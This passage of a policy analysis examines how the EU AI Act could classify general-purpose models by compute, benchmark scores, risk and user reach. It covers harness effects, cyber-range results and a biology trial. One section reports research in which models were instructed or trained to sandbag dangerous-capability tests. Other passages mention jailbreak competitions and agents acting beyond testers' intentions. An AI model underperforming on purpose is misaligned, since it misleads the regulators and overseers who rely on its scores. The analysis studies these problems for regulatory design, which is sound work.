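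Under the one-point rule in the JRC proposal, the benchmark would still have had plenty of room for higher scores. The proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling when a test contains errors, but the regulator has to find the errors first. OpenAI needed at least six engineers to check each problem, 18 months after an earlier review was supposed to have removed the flawed ones.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from deliberately training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch those who did. That doesn't deal with accidental contamination, since a developer that copies much of the public internet will copy the answers too. They also suggest keeping some questions secret, which is a better remedy but conflicts with their wish for public benchmarks that providers can run themselves, so the regulator would have to do more of the testing.

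Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Under the Act, this is the less dangerous error, because it imposes unnecessary duties on a model rather than exempting one that needs them.

### Tools and settings

A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. An agent needs a harness, the software that shows the model its situation, passes on its actions and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

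| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model can score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on how it is tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including one by The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had found earlier that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the higher figures, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests and reports both results.

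A threshold of 80% would include Astra under one harness and exclude it under the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies fairly, which suits a law that ranks models against each other. The adapter gives a more realistic measure of what a model could do in practice, because customers also get the features it uses.

Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that their method needs only the differences between models, so a basic harness is enough as long as everyone uses the same one. They would give agents a command line, a Python interpreter and a tool for editing code. This works if a better harness helps all models about equally, but Astra's results cast doubt on that. In the Standard harness, Astra scores twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, but in the adapter it scores slightly higher with low reasoning. If changing the harness can reverse the ranking of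 two settings of one model, it could probably also reverse the ranking of two models from different companies.

Question-and-answer tests are easier to standardise, and the study specifies in detail how to run them. Even so, a token limit that looked sensible was enough to cause R1's failure on tests of this kind.

### Deliberate underperformance

Companies normally want high scores, but some have a reason to want low ones when a high score brings legal duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The models did so and still performed well on harmless tests. The researchers were also able to train models to hide particular abilities or to hit a chosen score. A provider could use such training to keep a model just below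 a threshold.

Staged testing would make it easier for a provider to avoid classification. The provider would only have to lower its model's MMLU-Pro score below 65%, and nobody would run the other tests.

The JRC proposal relies mainly on reputation as a deterrent. Companies advertise their results on these benchmarks, so a poor score would suggest a poor product. This argument is convincing for tests that customers follow but weaker for older ones, because companies stop advertising a benchmark once it saturates or falls out of favour, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A provider could also advertise one version's results and submit another version of the model for the legal test.

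The other proposed safeguard is stronger: if the regulator runs the same test by the same method and gets a much better result, the regulator's figure counts. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, and at $1,000 per benchmark, running all six would cost at most $6,000 per model, a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. Repeating the test would expose a provider that had deliberately run it badly, but not one that had trained its model to do badly on it.

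### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continually updated scale of general capability based on the method of Ho and colleagues, solves some of these problems. The JRC formula requires a result for every model on every test, so the study had to estimate the missing ones. The ECI can compare two models evaluated on different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

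Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three values at once from the published and internal results, without using training compute or release dates. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

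WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in α. On WeirdML, where α is 0.08, Epoch expects a model with 140 points to score 39% and one with 150 points to score 59%. On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, it expects 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates the two models more clearly, but it saturates sooner.

The index has no maximum, so its designers can add harder tests as old ones saturate and keep the same scale. A regulator could set the threshold at a particular score and change it later without needing a new scale. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a threshold meant to follow it would need to rise about seven points every six months.

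There is also some evidence that the combined scale measures something beyond the tests that go into it. Ho and colleagues compared models' scores on the scale with the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of the five authors, but the code is public.

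The ECI still has most of the weaknesses of the benchmarks it uses. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular tests, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. A specialised model can also score low on the index even if it is very good in its own field. Ho and colleagues found a milder form of this among general models. Anthropic's models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test involving images, while Google's did the reverse.

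Using the index as a legal threshold would cause two problems. First, the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives o1 142.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but the 90% interval for Gemini runs from 142.6 to 147.3, so it isn't certain that Gemini would exceed a threshold set at o1's score. Second, Epoch recalculates the index when new results arrive, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. A model just below the threshold could therefore move above it because of new results for another provider's model. The regulator could avoid this by freezing the scores at each review, but then they would be up to six months out of date.

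### What testing adds to compute

Testing captures improvements that training compute doesn't reflect, such as better data, distillation and reasoning when answering. Outsiders can also check a result without knowing the model's size or how many chips its developer used. Anyone with access to Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 can run the four tests and see which does better. For a model released in 2026, a carefully run set of current benchmarks is much better evidence of high-impact capabilities than whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

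The main drawback of benchmarks is that they can't be run until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. By the time the results are in, the developer already has weights that someone could steal, and may be using the model internally. Testing unfinished versions helps only partly, because much of a model's ability can now come from the reinforcement learning at the end of training. Predicting the final scores from smaller models can't replace testing either, because Lourie and colleagues found that performance on single tasks is erratic.

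Estimated compute could therefore determine which developers must notify the Commission before training, and test results could determine which finished models count as the most advanced. The tests would have to include models below the compute threshold to find efficient ones like DeepSeek-V3. The staged design makes this practical because most providers of smaller models would only need to run MMLU-Pro, which many already do.

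## Whether a more capable model is a riskier one

Compute and benchmark scores can indicate which general-purpose models are the most capable, but they identify the most dangerous models only if greater capability means greater risk. Recital 111 states without argument that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Erben and colleagues, who defend compute as a measure of capability, consider the relationship between capability and risk poorly understood.

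### Capability, dangerous capability and risk

General capability is how well a model does across a wide range of tasks. A dangerous capability is a particular ability that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through growing a virus. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it also depends on things outside the model, such as who can use it, how well its safeguards work, how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared their targets are.

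A more capable model can pose less risk than a weaker one. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack. Model A, the more capable model, would raise each person's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its developer's filters stop 99% of them from getting help. Model B would raise the chance by only two points, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

Model A: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1 additional successful attack

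Model B: 1,000 × 1 × 0.02 = 20 additional successful attacks

If each attack does the same damage, model B, the weaker model, is 20 times as risky as model A. If both had the same safeguards and availability, model A would be five times as risky as model B. The premise in Recital 111 is therefore more plausible when a regulator compares models released in the same way than when it compares a closed model with an open one.

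### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators and companies need risk, capability and compute thresholds for different purposes. Society cares about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capability is easier to measure but less directly tied to harm, and compute is even easier to measure but even less directly tied to harm.

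| Threshold | What it limits | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Choosing models for closer scrutiny and early precautions, such as protecting the weights |
| Capability | What a model can do | Deciding when a model needs additional safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to set capability thresholds, and informing decisions about particular models |

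Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model raises the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

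Koessler and colleagues would use such limits mainly to choose capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how an ability could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. In the invented example, suppose society accepts at most five additional attacks and safeguards stop 90% of the 1,000 attackers. The other 100 get help, so the model could raise their chance of success by up to five percentage points without exceeding the limit. If the safeguards stop 99%, only 10 attackers get help and the model could raise their chance by up to 50 points, so the acceptable level of ability depends on how good the safeguards are.

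The risk from advanced AI is hard to estimate because there is little data on past harm, whereas aviation regulators have decades of accident records. The relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Companies also have a reason to keep a risk estimate low when a release depends on it. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

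For harms that already happen without AI, they prefer to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes. They want this measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for comparison is less clear. If a company may count its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, each company can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

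Koessler and colleagues approve of the Act's compute threshold because it leads to scrutiny and doesn't decide by itself whether a company may release a model. Koessler also co-wrote a defence of compute thresholds with Heim that was published the same year, so the two papers aren't independent support. The capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss are narrower than the one in Article 3(64). The company policies they cite set levels for particular abilities, such as help with biological weapons, whereas the Act compares a model's general capabilities with those of the most advanced models. Their argument therefore supports testing models for dangerous abilities once they are classified more than it supports using a general test score to measure danger.

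### Cyber attacks

The best recent evidence on a dangerous ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

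Real attacks require many steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a weakly defended corporate network. Capturing it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, has stronger security, and its designers planted no attack route for the model to find.

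| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
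| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from AISI's April report and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Those for Zero Energy come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With only ten runs per model, the difference between three and six solutions could easily be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too wide to be chance.

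AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that the length at which leading models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

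In cybersecurity, newer and generally stronger models are also better at dangerous tasks. The tests don't show why, because AISI tested only a handful of successive models, and their developers may have improved general reasoning, programming and security skills together. A general benchmark might therefore predict cyber ability well for these models but badly for one trained mainly on languages or medicine. A dangerous ability can also appear without a new model release, as it did when the later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower.

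It is less certain that greater cyber ability means greater risk. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but nobody monitoring the network or responding to the attack. AISI had turned off some Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they had no login credentials.

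For these reasons, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he nevertheless thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its findings a "floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results.

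Cost also affects risk because it limits how many people can attempt an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who could use such a model without safeguards could afford to attack many networks and succeed against the poorly defended ones.

Defenders can use the same abilities. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several advanced models to look for errors in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A more capable model could reduce successful attacks if defenders used it first, but a small company without security staff may not fix a flaw even after a model finds it.

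### Biological weapons

The evidence in biology is weaker and suggests a different conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

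Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped considerably or not at all.

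The trial comes closer to measuring risk than a biology quiz does, because it tests whether people with a model can do something that similar people cannot do without one. Laboratory work requires manual skill and practice, and a novice may still contaminate a dish even with help from a model that answers every written question correctly. The trial is therefore evidence against inferring a large danger directly from a high score on biology questions.

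The trial doesn't show that the danger is small in late 2026. Hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks, so a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more often than not. It used models from mid-2025, and AISI's tests show how much another ability changed in the following year and a half. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from advice on a specific problem.

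### Hazardous knowledge and resistance to misuse

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) used general benchmarks to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues did later. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. They were concerned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

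Hazardous knowledge, measured by multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, rose strongly with general capability. This supports part of the Act's reasoning, since a model that answers more questions correctly in general will usually answer more of them correctly on dangerous subjects too. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, did not rise in the same way. A more capable model can therefore have more harmful information to reveal without being better protected against jailbreaks.

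The models in that study are now old, but a larger, later experiment had a similar result on safeguards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an agent's resistance had little to do with its model's size or capability.

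These findings suggest that general capability predicts some dangerous abilities reasonably well but predicts the strength of safeguards poorly. Risk depends on both the abilities and the safeguards, so ranking models by capability will misplace those whose developers are unusually careful or careless.

### The JRC study of safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks test directly for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes using them alongside capability benchmarks to classify models, arguing that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk and that a model below the frontier can still pose a risk. The study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which Vanschoren co-wrote.

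All general-purpose models would first undergo inexpensive capability tests and some efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a minimum capability, or whose developers intended them for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would then undergo detailed tests for particular dangers.

Vanschoren considers cybersecurity quite well covered by existing tests, such as Meta's CyberSecEval, but describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, a manipulation test, one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. For loss of control, he points to the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own. This measures general ability as much as danger, since customers also pay for models that can work alone for longer. He also lists TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common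 falsehoods, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on it largely follow general capability, so a regulator who already uses capability tests would learn little from adding it.

The staged design would miss some of the models it is meant to find. A generally mediocre model that was unusually good at designing pathogens could score below the capability minimum and raise no concerns about manipulation or loss of control. Unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use, nobody would test its biology skills. Adding a short test for each type of danger to the first stage would largely solve this problem.

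Vanschoren calls the proposal a "dual trigger" but leaves unclear whether a model must meet both criteria, high capability and harmful behaviour, or only one. Requiring both would classify fewer models as high-impact than a capability test alone, while requiring only one would classify more. His argument about models below the frontier makes sense only if one is enough.

Safety benchmarks also measure different things. AI Luminate, developed by the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model with prompts in 12 hazard categories and records how often it gives an unacceptable answer. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A low failure rate may mean that the model contains no dangerous information, or that it contains a great deal but its safeguards withhold it. AISI removed this ambiguity in its network tests by switching the safeguards off.

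### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so they have the same training compute and underlying capability. Any threshold based on compute or capability must therefore treat them alike, even if the difference in safeguards makes one much riskier than the other.

Stricter safeguards don't by themselves show which version of a model is riskier. Suppose a company offers one version to ten million people with strict filters, and another to 2,000 vetted customers without them. (These figures are invented and don't describe Anthropic's products.) If one user in 100,000 is malicious, the public version has 100 malicious users, and filters that stop 99% of them leave one who gets help. The restricted version has a one-in-fifty chance of having even one malicious user, so it is less risky despite its weaker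 safeguards.

The comparison can change suddenly if someone publishes a reliable way around the filters. The public version could then help all 100 malicious users, while nothing would change for the restricted version. If the safeguards are mainly separate filters, a thief who copies the weights gets the same model from either version.

The Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would presumably share a classification. That makes sense for duties such as protecting the weights, which are common to both. Their risk assessments should still differ, because the provider has to consider how each version could harm its users or others.

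### Risk before or after mitigation

A regulator could classify a model by the risk it would pose without safeguards or by the risk that remains once they are in place. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to capabilities and impact but doesn't mention safeguards. This suggests classifying by the risk without safeguards, but the wording is ambiguous because good safeguards can reduce a model's harmful impact.

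The main argument for classifying models by their risk before mitigation is that classification brings a duty to mitigate. If good safeguards took a model out of the category, Article 55 would no longer require its provider to maintain them. The provider could then weaken them, and the model would need classifying again. EU law on major industrial accidents avoids this problem by classifying chemical sites according to the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, so having good safety equipment doesn't exempt a site from the rules that require it.

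Safeguards for the public also do not address some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights, and a developer that releases them openly cannot force users to keep its filters. Harm can also occur before release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) notes several incidents in which AI agents under evaluation did things their testers did not intend.

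The argument for assessing risk after mitigation is that this is the risk people are exposed to. Google made a version of this argument in 2023 with its example of two models that had equal compute but very different testing and monitoring. If both developers face the same duties, the careful one gets no credit, and the AI Office may use scarce staff time on a well-protected model while a poorly protected one waits. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that capability thresholds can be too strict if they ignore the likelihood of harm, which may be low if, for instance, malicious people have no access to the model.

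The answer also depends on the type of mitigation. If a developer leaves virology out of the training data and the model never learns it, even a test before mitigation should show that the ability is missing. A filter that blocks virology questions leaves the ability in place. Training a model to refuse falls between the two, because it changes the weights but further training can often undo it with little effort. A regulator could ask how much work it would take someone with the weights to recover the ability, and give credit only for mitigations that would be hard to reverse.

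The stronger argument is for classifying models by their risk before mitigation, because the Act's category determines who must assess and reduce risk. The category should therefore include models that are safe only because of active safeguards. Risk after mitigation is a better basis for deciding whether a provider may release a model, how much more protection it needs and which providers the AI Office should inspect first.

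### The Code of Practice and developers' danger levels

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice largely follows this division. It is a voluntary document, drafted by independent experts, that providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Vanschoren, who worked from its third draft, lists four types of systemic risk that providers must always assess, and the final version of July 2025 keeps them:

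- cyber offence, meaning help with large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making such attacks or accidents easier to cause
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's behaviour on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or correct an autonomous model

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks their models might pose. The list comes much closer to defining danger in absolute terms than Article 3(64) does, but it applies only after a model has been classified.

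For each of the four risks, a provider that signs the Code defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but the provider can add other measures, such as the model's tendency to behave harmfully or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be above those the model has reached, so that the provider knows in advance what to watch for. For example, a provider might place a model in the lowest cyber tier if it can break into a poorly defended network, in the middle tier if it can break into a hardened network, and in the highest if it can do so while a security team responds. The Zero Energy results would put the two Astra models in at least the middle tier of this invented scale.

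Whatever the model's tier, the provider may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable given its safeguards, with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add protection or hold the model back. Two versions of one model can therefore be in the same tier but need different decisions.

The tiers resemble the danger levels that leading developers had already set for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls an ability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have comparable policies. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI originally called its levels risk thresholds, although they described what a model could do. Under Koessler and colleagues' definitions, the levels were capability thresholds.

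Developers often have to assign levels without being sure that a model has reached them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, mainly because of concerns about biological weapons. This was a cautious response to inconclusive tests, but a company with less money or a stricter release schedule might have decided not to apply the protections.

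Danger levels are a better guide to risk than a general capability score because they concern particular routes to harm. They also stay fixed when competitors release better models. But each company chooses its own levels and largely tests its own models. Vanschoren points to the lack of common standards, which makes it hard to compare one company's "High" with another's.

The levels also cover only the models of companies that have adopted them. A developer without them could train an efficient model with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and publish its weights without testing it for any of the Code's four risks. The Act's duty to assess systemic risk would not apply unless the Commission found the model and classified it by another route.

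## User numbers and the risk of downstream systems

Most people use a general-purpose model through a product that another company has built on it, such as a writing assistant or a recruitment program. The AI Act classifies the product and the model separately, using different criteria, so a product can be classified as high-risk when its model is not classified as having systemic risk, and vice versa. The number of people who use a model can also count towards its classification.

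### High-risk systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become high-risk. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product-safety law that requires an outside body to assess the product. In the second, the provider intends the system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described it as a draft in mid-November.

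Neither route depends on how much computation went into the model or, according to Mondaq's summary of the draft, on actual use. The provider has to assess the intended purpose before putting the product on the market, so a CV-screening tool is high-risk before any employer uses it.

The recruitment uses in Annex III include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Leaving the final decision to a human recruiter doesn't take a tool out of the category. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

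Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some tools of this kind. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and explain why the system doesn't profile people. A program that converts CVs into a single file format might qualify, but one that scores applicants probably wouldn't, because scoring people from their personal data is a form of profiling.

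General chatbots are harder to classify because they have no single purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a tool like ChatGPT chooses its purpose, so a user who chooses a high-risk one may take on a provider's duties. The Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the company that sells the chatbot. If its terms, instructions and advertising present the product as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat it as high-risk. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service won't help if the company's website shows a recruiter ranking CVs with the chatbot. But if the company has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere and an employer uses the chatbot for it anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the intended purpose.

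### Four cases

Suppose model A took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and model B took 5 × 10^24. Model A's provider hasn't rebutted the presumption, and the Commission hasn't designated model B. On each model, one company builds an app that drafts poems and another builds a tool that screens job applicants.

| Case | Provider of the model | Provider of the product | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, poems | General and systemic-risk duties | Transparency duties | No specific duties for private use |
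| Model A, job applicants | General and systemic-risk duties, and an agreement with the tool's provider | High-risk duties | An employer's duties for high-risk systems |
| Model B, poems | General duties | Transparency duties | No specific duties for private use |
| Model B, job applicants | General duties, and an agreement with the tool's provider | High-risk duties | An employer's duties for high-risk systems |

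The poem app's provider must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and mark the poems as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* notes an exception for editing that doesn't substantially change a text's meaning, which would presumably cover an app that only corrects spelling. Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has also applied to apps that were on the market before August, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

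*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes how the Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system. The screening tool's provider must monitor the tool's performance after sale and report any serious incident within 15 days. The employer must follow the instructions, watch how the tool operates and tell its provider immediately about any serious incident. The providers of the tool and the model must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the model's provider will give.

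The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In theory, a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download would therefore need agreements with recruitment companies it doesn't know about.

The duties for screening tools begin in December 2027 and will apply to a tool already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that, as Legal 500 explains. An employer could therefore keep using an older tool for years without these protections.

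When a poem app uses model A, the model's provider has heavy duties and the app's provider has light ones. When a screening tool uses model B, the tool's provider has the heavy duties and the model's provider has the light ones. These results are consistent because duties on models and duties on applications address different harms. A screening tool can reject women because its model associates engineering with men, and a mediocre model can do this as easily as an excellent one. Testing the model's ability to attack computer networks wouldn't reveal the bias. The poem app doesn't use model A's ability to attack networks, but a customer with a different product could, and so could a thief who copied the weights.

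An incident can still fall outside both classifications. Suppose a distressed user dies by suicide after the poem app built on model B encourages it. The app isn't classified as high-risk and its model isn't classified as having systemic risk, so the model's provider has no duty under the Act to report the death. Meyers and colleagues find that only the app's provider must report it, under a general EU product safety law, and only if it has reason to believe the app is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

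### One flaw in many products

Model A's provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, but Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specifically require it to warn the companies that build on the model. Nor do those companies have to tell the provider about serious incidents in their own products. A company could therefore learn of a dangerous weakness in the model while hundreds of others keep selling products that share it.

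A flaw in a widely used model can spread to the products built on it, which is the main reason for treating the model as a risk to society even if each product seems minor. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI* refers to hundreds of millions of end users and potentially thousands of applications that extend the models further. A shared flaw also changes who is harmed. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the tools all make the same errors, 100 people are rejected by all ten employers, whereas if the errors were independent, almost certainly nobody would be.

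If the tools use unrelated models and their errors are independent, there will be about 1,000 wrongful rejections across about 650 people. The chance that all ten employers wrongly reject any given person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all the tools use one model and make exactly the same errors, there are still 1,000 wrongful rejections, but the same 100 people are rejected by all ten employers. An employer that checked its own tool would find a 10% error rate in both cases.

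Real products fall between these extremes. Companies give a model different instructions, train it further on their own data and add their own filters, so a flaw may appear in one product and not in another. Sharing a model also has an advantage when it runs on the provider's servers, because the provider can correct a flaw once for every product. But companies that have downloaded the weights each have to install the correction, and some never will.

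### The reach criteria

Annex XIII of the Act includes two measures of reach among the criteria for designation. Under point (f), the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, a threshold that dates back to the negotiators' December 2023 draft. Point (g) lists the number of registered end users but sets no threshold.

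The presumption in point (f) is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP. It settles only one of the criteria that the Commission must consider, so a model with 10,000 business users carries no extra duties until the Commission designates it. The measure is also crude, because a sole trader and a bank with ten million customers each count as one business user. The law's phrase "made available" suggests that a business could count even if it never used the model, which would make 10,000 users easy to reach for any model on a large cloud platform.

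*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful measure. The paper, from the same Joint Research Centre collection as Vanschoren's, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who asks a chatbot a question, but not someone who reads an article that the chatbot wrote. It excludes indirect exposure because nearly every internet user would otherwise fall within the reach of the major models.

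Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias in ordinary use. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation may sway a few of its users, and with millions of users it could considerably affect public debate. A model could also reinforce gender stereotypes when people ask it for stories, or spread American cultural norms to countries that don't share them. A model doesn't need to be near the frontier to do any of this. They accept that having many users doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes by itself, but they consider these milder harms almost certain to be happening already. They give examples of how the harms could come about but don't measure them, so "almost certainly" is stronger than their evidence supports.

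On this view, the harmless-looking poem app is part of the problem. Its stereotypes don't affect hiring decisions or break the rules for high-risk systems, but they may matter if tens of millions of people read them.

It is less clear that such harm fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Recital 111 accepts reach as a separate ground, and the European Commission has said that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through reach. The definition would still support a provider contesting a designation based mainly on user numbers.

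### How regulators would count users

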